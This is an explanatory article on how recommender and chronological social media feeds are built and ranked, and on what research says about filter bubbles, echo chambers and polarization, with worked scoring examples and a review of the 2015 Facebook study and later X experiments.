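# Algorithmic and chronological feeds: their effects on filter bubbles and public debate

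## How social media feeds are ordered and what a filter bubble is

A social media feed is the stream of posts people see when they open a platform such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or X (formerly Twitter). Platforms fill and order that stream in two main ways. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts the user follows, newest first. A recommender feed, also called an algorithmic feed, shows posts that a system has selected and ordered by predicting how the user will respond to each one. Most large platforms now open on a recommender feed.

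Critics argue that feeds ordered by prediction show people too little of what their political opponents think and favour posts that make public debate angrier. Other researchers answer that people mostly choose whom they associate with, online and offline, and that the ordering has little effect on what they see. The two sides often use the same words to mean different things, and some of the disagreement can be resolved by explaining what a ranking system does with a post.

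### Building a recommender feed

A hundred posts can be arranged in more than 10^156 ways, according to testimony on ranking algorithms from MIT (2021). No system can compare that many feeds, so platforms score each post individually and then sort them. X published much of how it does this in March 2023 and again in January 2026, so its system is a convenient example.

X's system first gathers a pool of candidate posts. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that the 2023 version collected roughly 1,500 posts for each request, about half from accounts the user followed and the rest from accounts they didn't. According to X, the 2026 version uses the same two sources. To find posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, the system converts the user's history and each post into lists of numbers, then retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. It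 then removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

Next, a model estimates the probability that the user will take each of fifteen actions on each remaining post, including liking it, replying, reposting, pausing over it, following its author, and reporting it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan summarises the method as predicting a user's engagement from how similar users engaged with similar posts. Similarity is determined mostly from past behaviour. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves records of over half a million videos.

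These predictions are not very accurate for any one person. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with a little over 5%. Narayanan argues that the predictions are accurate in aggregate, which is enough to find the posts that will do well with a large audience or a particular niche.

The system then folds the predictions into a single score, a weighted sum:

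score(user, post) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here each p is the predicted probability of one action and each w is the weight the platform gives that action. Actions that suggest dislike, such as blocking or reporting, carry negative weights. Li and Gao distinguish the probabilities, which are forecasts that can be right or wrong, from the weights, which are the platform's judgement of what each reaction is worth.

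Platforms often revise that judgement. Narayanan noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that Twitter's 2023 release was the first time a major platform had published its formula, and the company kept the weights separate from the code because it changed them so often. In that release, a reply counted 13.5, a retweet 1 and a like 0.5. In August 2026, X published new weights that cut the reply to 5. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, reported Business Insider's reading of the same release, in which copying a post's link counts about 20, forty times as much as a like.

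The list of predicted actions changes too. The 2023 formula apparently left out pausing over a post, which Narayanan welcomed because people pause over trash they would never choose to share. The 2026 system does predict pausing. By October 2026, X's owner, Elon Musk, was describing models in development that would better predict viewing time and whether people finish reading, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026).

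In the last stage, X adjusts the scores and sorts the posts. It lowers the scores of additional posts by the same author, so that one prolific account does not fill the screen, and also adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow. It then keeps the highest-scoring posts and runs a final check for deleted posts, spam and gore.

Engagement-based ranking orders posts by how likely a user is to click, like, reply to or share them, or by how long the user is expected to view them. Platform owners want advertising revenue and returning users, but they can't trace either to the choice of a single post. They favour engagement as a substitute measure because a like or a reply arrives immediately and is tied to a particular post. This measure can mislead. YouTube ranked videos by clicks until 2012, which filled the site with clickbait thumbnails, and then switched to expected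 watch time. Platforms can also rank by other measures. Bridging-based ranking, for example, favours posts that appeal to people who usually disagree with each other.

### A worked example with six posts

Suppose a user opens an app at noon and reads four posts before putting the phone away. Six posts are available. The user follows the local newspaper, a friend, a football club and a political columnist, and does not follow the other two accounts. The platform gives a like a weight of 1, a reply 10 and a hide −20. (The ratio of reply to like matches X's August 2026 weights. Everything else is invented, and the rates are higher than real ones to keep the arithmetic readable.)

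| Post | Time | Source | Like | Reply | Hide | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Report on the council budget | 11:55 | Newspaper, followed | 4% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.05 |
| B. Holiday photo | 11:40 | Friend, followed | 30% | 3% | 0.5% | 0.50 |
| C. New kick-off time | 11:10 | Football club, followed | 6% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.06 |
| D. Attack on the party the user votes for | 10:20 | Stranger, not followed | 5% | 9% | 2% | 0.55 |
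| E. Column criticising the mayor | 9:30 | Columnist, followed | 8% | 6% | 1% | 0.48 |
| F. Cooking video | 8:00 | Stranger, not followed | 20% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.20 |

Post D's score, for instance, is 0.05 × 1 + 0.09 × 10 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.55.

The chronological feed shows only posts from the four followed accounts, in the order A, B, C, E. The recommender feed shows the four highest-scoring posts out of all six, in the order D, B, E, F. The column (E) moves up from fourth place to third. The budget report and the kick-off time drop out, although the user follows the accounts that posted them, and two posts by strangers (D and F) come in. D ranks first because the system predicts that the user will argue with it.

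Post D is cross-cutting content, meaning it comes from a source on the other political side from the user. Content from the user's own side is called like-minded content. In this invented example, the recommender feed includes an opposing view that the chronological feed lacked, but the post is hostile. The example is not evidence about real feeds, but it shows that a feed can contain more opposing views without improving debate. Researchers measure such shifts as amplification, which is how much more often people see a post, or a type of post, in a recommender feed than in a chronological one.

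Small changes to the weights reorder the feed even when the predictions about the user stay the same. If a reply is worth 2 instead of 10, the order becomes B, F, A, E, C, D. The attack falls from first place to last, and the budget report returns to the four visible posts. If a reply is worth 27 times as much as a like, as it was on Twitter in 2023, the column overtakes the holiday photo and the two political posts take the top two places.

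### Which accounts, what order, whose data

The feed with A, B, C, E differs from the one with D, B, E, F in several ways. A platform can set each of these separately, though public argument about feeds tends to treat them as a single choice.

One choice is which accounts supply the posts. Edelson (2025), in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, uses the industry term "inventory" for this supply and treats it separately from the data and goals used in ranking. A follow-only feed takes its inventory from followed accounts, but it still includes strangers' posts when followed accounts repost them. If the friend in the example had reposted the attack at 11:50, it would have appeared second in the chronological feed without any prediction.

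A follow-only feed is not necessarily chronological, because the platform can put its posts in any order. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, even platforms built around following tend to rank posts with a recommendation algorithm, though they do not use it to decide which posts to include. In the example, ranking only the posts from the four followed accounts by score gives the order B, E, C, A, which puts the newest post last.

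The remaining choice is whether the platform profiles its users, which means automatically using personal data to infer their interests or behaviour. Profiling does not require anyone to fill in a form. Some Netflix users complained that the service seemed to match film thumbnails to their race, and Netflix replied that it does not ask for race. Narayanan argues in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that both can be true, because a system that personalises by viewing history can reconstruct something close to race without anyone intending it. A feed can therefore still involve profiling after the demographic fields are deleted from the database.

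A feed without profiling isn't necessarily chronological. A platform could show everyone in a country the day's most-liked posts, which requires no knowledge of the individual and doesn't depend on recency or on whom the user follows. A feed can also run newest first and still depend on profiling. If the four highest-scoring posts in the example are sorted by time, the feed shows B, D, E and F, but a prediction about the user determined which posts were included.

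| Feed | Accounts that supply posts | Order | Profiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | Followed | Newest first | No |
| Ranked follow-only feed | Followed | Predicted response | Yes |
| Recommender feed | Usually followed and unfollowed | Predicted response | Yes |
| National most-liked list | Any | Total likes | No |
| Recommended posts sorted by time | Followed and unfollowed | Newest first | Yes |

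The distinction matters for interpreting experiments. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared X's two feeds. The recommender feed added posts from unfollowed accounts and reordered the rest, hiding some of them. A difference between people on the two feeds could come from the added posts, the order, or both. The distinction also matters for law, because a platform can comply with a rule requiring a feed without profiling in several ways, and a chronological feed is only one of them.

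### How ranked feeds became the default

Online shops used recommendation systems well before social networks did. Amazon deployed one in the late 1990s and Netflix followed in 2000, while the social platforms of the 2000s mostly showed people what their contacts had posted. The platforms' later move to ranked feeds is usually explained by volume. According to ISD's *Suggested for You* (2022), most platforms came to host far more than anyone could read, so they switched from showing the most recent posts to showing the "most interesting" ones. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds. When there are more posts than people can read, a chronological feed is selective too, because users see only what was posted shortly before they logged in.

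Facebook changed how it ordered its feed gradually. In 2010 it used a hand-written formula called EdgeRank, which scored each post by how close the user seemed to be to the poster, what kind of item it was (photos counted for more than text) and how old it was. The feed ran roughly newest first, with exceptions for close friends. Facebook then replaced EdgeRank with machine learning, and in 2018 it introduced "meaningful social interactions", a weighted sum of predicted likes, comments and other reactions, adjusted for the user's closeness to the poster. The company said it aimed to show more from friends and family and less from media and brands.

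Twitter kept its feed in chronological order for longer. Until 2016, the feed consisted almost entirely of posts and retweets from accounts the user followed. That year, Twitter introduced a ranked feed, and Instagram switched from chronological to ranked ordering.

After these changes to the order of posts, platforms also changed where the posts came from. ByteDance launched TikTok in 2016 around a feed that barely depends on whom the user follows, and its success pushed older platforms to show more posts from strangers. Narayanan described Facebook and Instagram as still making this second change, and Instagram reversed some of its changes because users objected strongly. People who miss "the old feed" may want the chronological order that ended around 2016 or the posts from familiar accounts that started to become less common some years later, and bringing back each would require a different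 change.

Platforms today tend to show a recommender feed first and offer an alternative alongside it. X has a "For You" feed and a "Following" feed (R Street, 2025; Stanford HAI, *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You*, 2026). "For You" was the default in 2023, and 76% of the participants in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues were already using it when they joined. Facebook and Instagram each added a separate view of recent posts from followed accounts in 2022 but did not make it the default. TikTok's users spend almost all their time on its "For You" page, and YouTube mixes subscriptions with recommendations but heavily favours recommendations. Platforms are still moving towards recommender feeds. Reddit, whose users had long organised their reading around topic communities, introduced a "For You" feed of tailored recommendations in October 2026 (Hutchinson, *Reddit introduces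 For You feed*, 2026). A few services let people plug in middleware, which is third-party software that selects or ranks posts for them.

### Filter bubbles, echo chambers and selective exposure

The activist and writer Eli Pariser popularised the term "filter bubble" in a 2011 book of that name. Later writers have applied it to almost any one-sided mix of information, which makes it hard to test. In the narrower sense needed for research, a person is in a filter bubble when personalised selection narrows what they see and they did not deliberately choose that narrowing. An echo chamber is a group whose members mostly hear one another, whatever the cause. Selective exposure is people's tendency to choose sources they agree with.

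"Filter bubble" refers to personalised selection narrowing what one person sees, "echo chamber" to a group whose members mostly hear views they already share, and "selective exposure" to people's habit of choosing content they agree with. All three can be present at once. To show a filter bubble, a researcher has to compare what someone sees with what the same person would have seen without personalised selection, so a screenshot of a one-sided feed is not enough.

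Someone who follows forty accounts, all on the political left, and reads them in a chronological feed has a one-sided feed. This is selective exposure, not a filter bubble, because the person chose the accounts and no system selected the posts. The person is also in an echo chamber if those accounts mostly follow and repost one another, but probably not if they include journalists who often argue with conservatives. A family group chat in which nobody ever dissents is also an echo chamber, even though no algorithm ranks its messages.

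Suppose a user follows twenty liberal and twenty conservative accounts and uses a ranked follow-only feed. Because the user seldom likes conservative posts, the system ranks them so low that the user never scrolls far enough to see them. This is a filter bubble even though every post remains in the feed, because the ranking narrows the mixture the user chose.

Some cases are hard to classify because the system learns from what people do. If a user presses "not interested" on every post from the other side, the narrowing that follows is largely deliberate. If the user only lingers a second longer on posts from their own side, the narrowing is hard to call a choice, and it counts as a filter bubble under the definition. Most behaviour falls between these two, and reasonable people will classify the same feed differently. A study that counts every click as the user's choice will find fewer filter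 bubbles than one that counts only follows and explicit settings.

Personalised selection can also influence whom users choose to follow, which makes it harder to distinguish from selective exposure. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's recommender feed led some users to follow conservative activist accounts, and that these users still followed the accounts after switching the algorithm off. Because they had chosen to follow the accounts, their chronological feeds would suggest selective exposure, even though the recommender feed had introduced them to the accounts. Comparing the two feeds on a single day would miss the algorithm's earlier effect on whom they followed.

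None of the three terms covers a feed full of the other side's worst posts, like the stranger's attack in the example. Engagement-based ranking could plausibly produce such a feed, since Stanford HAI reports a study of 715 X users which found that people were more likely to engage with content they disagree with. This feed would be the opposite of a filter bubble but might still do harm. Evidence that recommender feeds contain plenty of content from opposing sides therefore rebuts the claim that they narrow what people see, but not the claim that they damage public debate.

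### Polarization and how experiments measure it

That second charge is usually about polarization, which also has more than one meaning. Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Researchers commonly measure it in surveys with a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Someone who gives their own party 80 and the other party 25 has a gap of 55. Issue polarization is the distance between the political sides' positions on policy issues such as taxation or immigration.

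Disagreement over policy and dislike of the other side can change independently, so Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) reported them as separate outcomes of their Facebook and Instagram experiment in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*. Two parties may agree on most policies and still detest each other. A feed can also change opinions without changing either measure. If it moved everyone on both sides the same distance to the right, the gap between them would stay the same. An experiment that finds no effect on polarization therefore does not show that the feed has no political effect.

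Experiments on feed ordering randomly assign people to different feeds and compare the groups some weeks later. Some participants switch back to their previous feed, so researchers normally report the intention-to-treat effect, which is the average difference between the groups as assigned, whether or not everyone complied. Excluding the people who switched back would bias the comparison, because people who abandon a chronological feed probably differ from those who keep it.

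However, the intention-to-treat effect understates the effect of actually using a feed when some people don't use the one they were assigned. Suppose using a recommender feed raises a person's score on an attitude scale by 10 points, and 85% of each group use their assigned feed while the other 15% use the opposite one. The average score rises by 8.5 points in the group assigned to the recommender feed, and by 1.5 points in the group assigned to the chronological feed because 15% of its members use the recommender feed. The intention-to-treat effect is the difference of 7 points, although the effect of using the feed is 10.

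Compliance in the X experiment was around this level. 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time, and browser extension data showed a figure of 89% among those who installed it. An intention-to-treat effect seems close to what a legislator would want to know, which is what happens when a platform moves people to another feed and some of them switch back. But Gauthier and colleagues paid participants to stay on their assigned feed. A platform that changed its default would not, so more people would probably switch back and the average effect would be smaller.

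## The case that recommender feeds narrow exposure

The worry that personalised news would narrow people's view of the world predates recommender feeds. In 1995 the MIT technologist Nicholas Negroponte predicted a "Daily Me", a news package in which the reader would choose every part in advance. In *Republic.com* (2001), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein turned this prediction into a warning, asking whether it is good for democracy when people can limit their reading to opinions they already hold.

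In that first version, readers did the filtering. Sunstein (2018) argues in *#Republic* that platforms now do it too, so nobody needs to build a Daily Me any more: "Others are creating it for you right now". Sunstein holds that free expression in a democracy requires more than the absence of censorship. People should also come across material they would not have chosen, and most citizens should have a wide range of experiences in common. Sunstein expects group polarization when those chance encounters are missing, and in a 2017 interview republished by Harvard Law School described it as the tendency of people who listen to others like themselves to become more extreme and more confident.

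Eli Pariser's 2011 book blamed software for narrowing what people see. An extract in Outlook Business' *Cause for Concern* describes the new filters as "prediction engines" that extrapolate from what a person has done and what similar people like. Pariser thought this differed from partisan newspapers and cable channels because each person is alone in the bubble, cannot see it, and did not choose to enter it. Someone who turns on Fox News knows roughly what slant to expect, but with a personalised filter, he told the New Statesman, "you don't know how your view of the world is being edited".

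Pariser's evidence was mostly anecdotal. In the best-known example, which Pariser recounted to Democracy Now!, the top ten links from a search on Egypt did not mention the uprising there. Different results for two people show that a search engine personalises, but not that either person's politics caused the difference. Pariser also worried that feeds would leave out important but unpopular stories. In The Marginalian's *The Filter Bubble* (2011), an interview published with the book, Pariser pointed out that few people clicked on news about Afghanistan although their country was at war there. A feed could omit such news even if it balanced left and right.

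More recent critics tend to blame engagement-based ranking in particular. The University of Rochester's *Your social media feed is built to agree with you* (2026) describes a platform responding when a user pauses on a post that questions climate change. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) argues that other people's behaviour also matters. In its model, users with more extreme views engage more actively, so their favourite articles rise in the ranking and reach moderate readers on the same side. In an accompanying experiment with news articles, personalised ranking that rewarded engagement changed what people clicked, although participants may behave differently on a real platform.

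### The argument step by step

Put together, the case runs as follows:

1. People respond more often to posts they agree with than to posts they disagree with.
2. The ranking system picks up this difference, because it learns from responses.
3. It shows each person more of what that person responded to, which brings in more responses of the same kind.
4. People do not notice the change and never agreed to it, so they do not correct for it.
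5. Public debate needs citizens who meet opposing views and have some material in common.

The claim about agreement is weaker than it looks because it depends on which response the platform counts. People may like posts from their own side and argue with posts from the other.

The claim about consent has weakened since 2011, because a user who stays on X's "For You" feed when "Following" is available has to some extent chosen it. But the user cannot tell from the feed's label which posts the ranking left out, so their absence is hard to notice.

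The last step is a value judgement, and Sunstein says that the central claims of *#Republic* "are not empirical". He grants that many people are curious about opposing views and that most browsing time goes to mainstream sites. Data on feeds can't refute the ideal, but they can show whether feeds are what keeps people from it.

Two people could each have a feed that is half cross-cutting and not share a single post, so exposure to opposing material does not guarantee common material. Some simulations, however, conflict with Pariser's picture of a person alone in a bubble. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) trained simulated recommenders on behaviour that earlier recommendations had influenced, and users became more alike. In *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (2019), Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar found that simulated users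 narrowed their own consumption without any recommender, and that recommendations widened it while making users more similar. Both models deal with items in general, so they are limited evidence about partisan news, but they show that personalisation does not automatically narrow what people see.

### The feedback loop in numbers

Suppose a user's feed has 100 political posts, 50 like-minded and 50 opposing. The user clicks 10% of the like-minded posts and 6% of the opposing ones, giving 5 clicks and 3 clicks. If the platform divides the next feed in proportion to clicks, like-minded posts get 5/8 of it, or 62.5%. The user then clicks at the same rates, and the platform divides the feed again.

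| Feed | Like-minded | Opposing | Clicks per 100 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 8.0 |
| 2 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 8.5 |
| 3 | 73.5% | 26.5% | 8.9 |
| 4 | 82.2% | 17.8% | 9.3 |
| 5 | 88.5% | 11.5% | 9.5 |

Each update multiplies the ratio of like-minded to opposing posts by 10/6, so after n updates

like-minded ÷ opposing = (starting ratio) × (10/6)ⁿ

In this example, the user clicks 6% of opposing posts in the fifth feed, just as in the first, because the user's tastes never change. But opposing posts fall from 37.5% of the user's clicks to about 7%, and anyone who looked only at the click record would conclude that the user had lost interest in the other side. Total clicks also rise by almost a fifth, so a platform that measures success by engagement has no reason to intervene.

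A smaller preference narrows the feed just as much, but more slowly. If users click on 10% of like-minded items and 9% of others, the like-minded share takes 20 updates to pass 88.5%.

*Modeling Rabbit-Holes on YouTube* (2023) similarly assumes that the chance of recommending a type of video is proportional to how many videos of that type are already in the viewing history. Real platforms do not divide feeds in proportion to clicks. Sorting posts by score could narrow a feed faster if nearly every like-minded post outscores nearly every opposing one, or hardly at all if a post's topic and author affect its score much more than its politics does.

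### What weakens the loop

One way to limit this narrowing is to include random posts, which keep giving the user chances to click on the other side. Suppose the platform fills 20% of every feed with posts picked at random, half from each side, and divides only the remaining 80% by clicks. After four updates the like-minded share is 74.8% instead of 88.5%, and it eventually levels off at 79%.

That result depends on the user's tastes staying fixed. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) simulated a user whose interest in an item shifted slightly each time it appeared, depending on whether the user clicked. Each recommender showed five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. Four of the five recommenders soon narrowed to about five items, and the exception picked items at random. Adding a little randomness to a recommender that knew the user's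 interests exactly made those interests drift faster, because it exposed the user to the items that hooked them most. Adding more randomness slowed the drift. Jiang and colleagues recommend constant exploration and a steadily growing pool of items, so that no item has to come up too often. A social feed's supply of new posts won't help much if they all repeat the same viewpoint.

Changing the ranking goal could also curb the narrowing. If the platform counted each click on an opposing post as one and two-thirds clicks, the two sides would receive equal credit and the feed would stay at 50%. Ranking posts by something other than clicks, such as how informative readers find them, would break the loop wherever that quality is unrelated to political side.

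A fixed supply of posts can also limit how much ranking narrows exposure. If the accounts in a follow-only feed publish 50 like-minded and 50 opposing posts a day, a user who reads 80 of them must see at least 30 opposing posts, so the like-minded share can't exceed 62.5% however the platform orders them. But if the user reads only 30, all of them could be like-minded. Instagram's report that its users saw 30% of the posts in their feeds in 2016 suggests that many people would read too few posts for the fixed supply to guarantee them any opposing ones.

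Users may also get bored. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) notes that boredom creates a negative feedback loop, in which repetition reduces interest. Suppose the user in the example grew bored with like-minded posts, and their click rate on them fell to 6% once those posts made up 80% of the feed. The narrowing would then stop at that point.

### A different charge: more of the other side, at its worst

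The argument so far assumes that users respond most to posts they agree with. If the two rates are swapped, so that the user responds to 6% of like-minded posts and 10% of opposing posts, which make the user angry, each pass through the loop lowers the like-minded share, from 50% to 37.5%, 26.5%, 17.8% and then 11.5%. This user may end up with a worse opinion of the other side than someone who never hears from it.

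Critics often combine the complaint that feeds show people content that confirms their identity with the complaint that feeds show them content that outrages them. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), for example, summarizes the common worry as selection for "identity-confirming, sensational, and polarizing content". However, the two kinds of content will often come from opposite sides of a debate.

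Some evidence from X supports the second complaint. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), the study of 715 American users that Stanford HAI described, compared each user's stated values, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values expressed in the posts in their two feeds. Posts from followed accounts tended to match the user's values, while the recommender feed favoured posts that clashed with them. Petrova (2026) writes in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* that users generally liked and reposted posts that matched their values. The posts they replied to matched less well, and those that Democrats replied to were on average slightly opposed to their values. Gault (2026) reports in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*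 that replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but X gives them much more weight than likes.

The researchers infer a loop in which people argue with a post and are then shown more like it. They did not observe the loop directly, since they did not vary anyone's feed. Petrova also reports that the most popular posts on X leaned towards Republican values, which could explain part of the mismatch for Democrats even if nobody replied. The mismatch is also in values, which do not correspond exactly to party.

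Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, measured hostility more directly. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets from the ranked and the chronological feeds of 806 Twitter users and asked the users about each tweet. Tweets in the ranked feed expressed more animosity towards the political opponents of the tweet's author, by 0.24 standard deviations (a unit based on how much tweets normally vary). Political tweets in the ranked feed also expressed more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Users felt worse about the opposing political side after reading the ranked tweets, and they wanted the political tweets in the ranked feed less than those in the chronological feed. These are reactions to single tweets, so they do not establish a lasting change in attitudes.

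Counting posts by political side can miss this kind of selection. Suppose a feed starts with 50% like-minded posts, 40% civil opposing posts and 10% angering opposing posts. The user responds to 10% of the like-minded posts, 6% of the civil opposing posts and 15% of the angering ones. The platform again divides each new feed in proportion to the responses each type received.

| Feed | Like-minded | Civil opposing | Angering opposing |
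|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 40.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 56.2% | 27.0% | 16.9% |
| 3 | 57.5% | 16.6% | 25.9% |
| 4 | 54.1% | 9.4% | 36.5% |
| 5 | 47.3% | 4.9% | 47.8% |

Almost all the civil opposing posts have gone by the fifth feed, although opposing posts overall went from 50% of the first feed to 53% of the fifth. An auditor who compared those two feeds by political side would therefore report little change, and one who stopped at the third feed would report mild narrowing.

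### Why the remedies pull apart

If recommender feeds narrow exposure, they should show fewer opposing posts than a chronological feed drawn from the same accounts, and their users should know less about what the other side thinks. If they instead select for hostility, users may see just as many opposing posts or more, but the posts may be more hostile and users may come to feel less warmly towards the other side.

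A platform that tries to counter narrowing by adding posts from the other side may add just the ones that start fights if it chooses them by predicted engagement. Members of the X research team make this point in Fast Company Middle East's *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, where they argue that showing people opposing views and leaving them to work through the disagreement themselves may increase polarization.

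Ranking posts by what people say they want to see can make a feed less hostile, but it can also narrow it. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each user's roughly 20 collected tweets by whether the user wanted more like them. The resulting feed was less angry and hostile, almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side. Attacks on the user's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. There may have been little civil disagreement available, because there were so few tweets to choose from and about half had originally been picked for engagement. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without the extra tilt towards the user's own side.

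A chronological feed would stop both loops, because it does not respond to clicks or replies. It would not address Sunstein's concern if people follow only accounts they agree with. Nor would it undo what posters have already learned from ranking. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking rewards some messages, posters learn which ones spread, and the supply available to everyone gradually changes. A user who switches to a chronological feed would still be reading posts by people who write for the ranked feed.

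## The case that users' own choices matter more

Sceptics of the loops described so far argue that people narrow their news even without a ranking system. People make friends at school, at work and in their neighbourhoods, and those friends tend to resemble them (researchers call this homophily), so the supply of posts leans to one side before any system ranks it. Users then skip some of the opposing news that does reach them. The strongest version of this view adds that these same friends share news with people who would never look for it, so someone who gives up social media may see fewer viewpoints than before. If the sceptics are right, a chronological feed would change little, because users would keep the same friends and habits.

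### The 2015 Facebook study

The best-known numbers behind this view come from a 2015 paper by three Facebook researchers, Bakshy, Messing and Adamic. *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* studied 10.1 million American users who stated their political leaning on their profiles. Over the six months from July 2014 to January 2015, the researchers tracked 226,000 "hard" news stories (politics and world affairs, as opposed to sport or celebrities). They scored each story by the average politics of the people who shared it. Fox News stories averaged +0.80 (conservative) and Huffington Post stories −0.65 (liberal). The score measures the politics of a story's sharers, not the story's slant, so an article in a liberal newspaper that embarrassed Democrats could count as conservative.

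The researchers then measured how much of the news was cross-cutting at each stage between a friend's post and a user's click. Bakshy, Adamic and Messing (2015), in *Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook*, the company's own summary, give these shares:

| Cross-cutting share of hard news | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| If random users had supplied it | 45% | 40% |
| Shared by the user's friends | 23% | 34% |
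| Seen in the user's feed | 22% | 33% |
| Clicked by the user | 20% | 29% |

Friends account for most of the narrowing. For liberals, the cross-cutting share falls by 25 percentage points from the top row to the bottom, and 22 of those points are lost before Facebook ranks anything. For conservatives, 6 of the 11 points are lost before ranking. The top row is only a baseline for comparison, because nobody gets their news from random strangers.

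Ranking lowered the share of opposing stories by about one percentage point for each group. Liberals were 8% less likely to see an opposing story that a friend had shared than an agreeing one, and conservatives were 5% less likely. This effect is small given how many stories the system filtered out. Friends' shares created about 3.8 billion chances for a user to see a story, and only 903 million of those, roughly a quarter, led to the story appearing on the user's screen. A system designed to favor agreement could have filled that quarter almost entirely with like-minded stories.

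Bakshy and colleagues found that conservatives were 17% less likely to click an opposing story than an agreeing one, and liberals were 6% less likely, after adjusting for the fact that people click less on stories lower in the feed. The figure for liberals is smaller than the 8% effect of ranking. The paper's conclusion that individual choices limited exposure more than algorithms did therefore holds for conservatives and for the two groups combined, but not for liberals on this measure.

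### Objections and replies

Critics first objected to the sample. In Social Media Collective's *The Facebook “It’s Not Our Fault” Study* (2015), Christian Sandvig pointed out that only 9% of Facebook users stated their politics on their profiles, and that the researchers could interpret fewer than half of those statements. That left about 4% of users, who were unusual in sharing their politics with everyone they knew.

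Bakshy and colleagues replied in *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* (2015) that the 10.1 million made up 25% of active American adults on Facebook. The two percentages imply pools of about 250 million and 40 million people, so the disagreement is mostly about who counts as a user. They conceded that the sample was more male and more active than other users, and probably more political. They also reported a preliminary finding that people with weaker affiliations had more cross-cutting news at every stage. If that pattern extends to people who state no politics, the study understates how mixed an ordinary user's feed was, though the finding doesn't show whether ranking treated those users differently.

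The objection that Facebook employed and funded all three researchers is harder to answer. Sandvig read the paper's emphasis on individual choice as an alibi. The paper states that the company placed no restrictions on design or publication beyond its data policy and ethics review, and the researchers released summary data and code. But outsiders could not inspect the ranking system or repeat the study without Facebook's cooperation. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, writing in Noema, objected that the paper treated the algorithm as a natural phenomenon when it was a product that Facebook changed all the time. The one-point effect describes Facebook's system during the six months studied.

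Sandvig's deeper objection was that choice and ranking can't be treated as competing causes, because they act in sequence. Users choose from what the system has already filtered, and the system filters partly on what they chose before. If a conservative rarely clicks on liberal stories, the system shows fewer of them, and the table attributes the result to ranking. If the system ranks a friend's posts so low that the user forgets about that friend, the loss may later look like a result of whom the user knows.

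More recent work gives this objection some support. Callum Shaw used Meta's data on American news sharing from 2017 to 2019 to estimate how strongly sharing by one political group predicted what other groups saw. Homophily measured this way rose by 117% when Facebook updated its algorithm. People do not replace their friends that quickly, so a jump of that size suggests that the platform decides to a large extent which friends' news people see. The later X experiment, in which the recommender feed changed whom people followed, provides similar evidence.

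The evidence is also old. In 2014 a Facebook feed consisted largely of posts from friends, which is why friends could dominate the result. On TikTok and in X's "For You" feed, the system itself finds much of the content, so friends' shares have no obvious equivalent.

### Bruns's critique of the filter bubble

Axel Bruns, a media scholar at Queensland University of Technology, goes further than the Facebook researchers, doubting that filter bubbles exist outside a few unusual settings. In *Filter bubble*, Bruns (2019) argues that neither Pariser nor Sunstein defined their terms clearly, so each research team made up its own definition and the results can't be compared. Pariser's argument began with search engines, and Bruns cites three studies from 2018 that found large overlaps between the search results different people received.

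Bruns argues mainly that most people don't use social media for politics. Their contacts include relatives, colleagues and people who share a hobby, who bring different opinions into one feed. In a Pew survey before the 2016 American election, only 23% of Facebook users and 17% of Twitter users said that most people in their networks shared their political beliefs. More than a quarter had blocked or unfriended someone over political content. Bruns takes the blocking as proof that algorithms had failed to isolate people. It can also fairly be described as selective exposure, because users were doing the filtering that Pariser feared software would do for them.

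Committed partisans are not isolated from opposing views either. Bruns cites a 2011 browsing study in which visitors to white supremacist sites were much more likely than ordinary news readers to also visit the *New York Times*, because they wanted to know what their enemies were thinking.

Much of this depends on how strictly "filter bubble" is defined. Bruns defines it as a group whose members prefer to communicate with one another "to the exclusion of outsiders". Hardly anyone is that isolated. But a ranking system could halve the opposing posts in someone's feed without isolating them, and that would still be a filter bubble under a looser definition. Bruns's evidence is strong against sealed bubbles but much less informative about partial narrowing.

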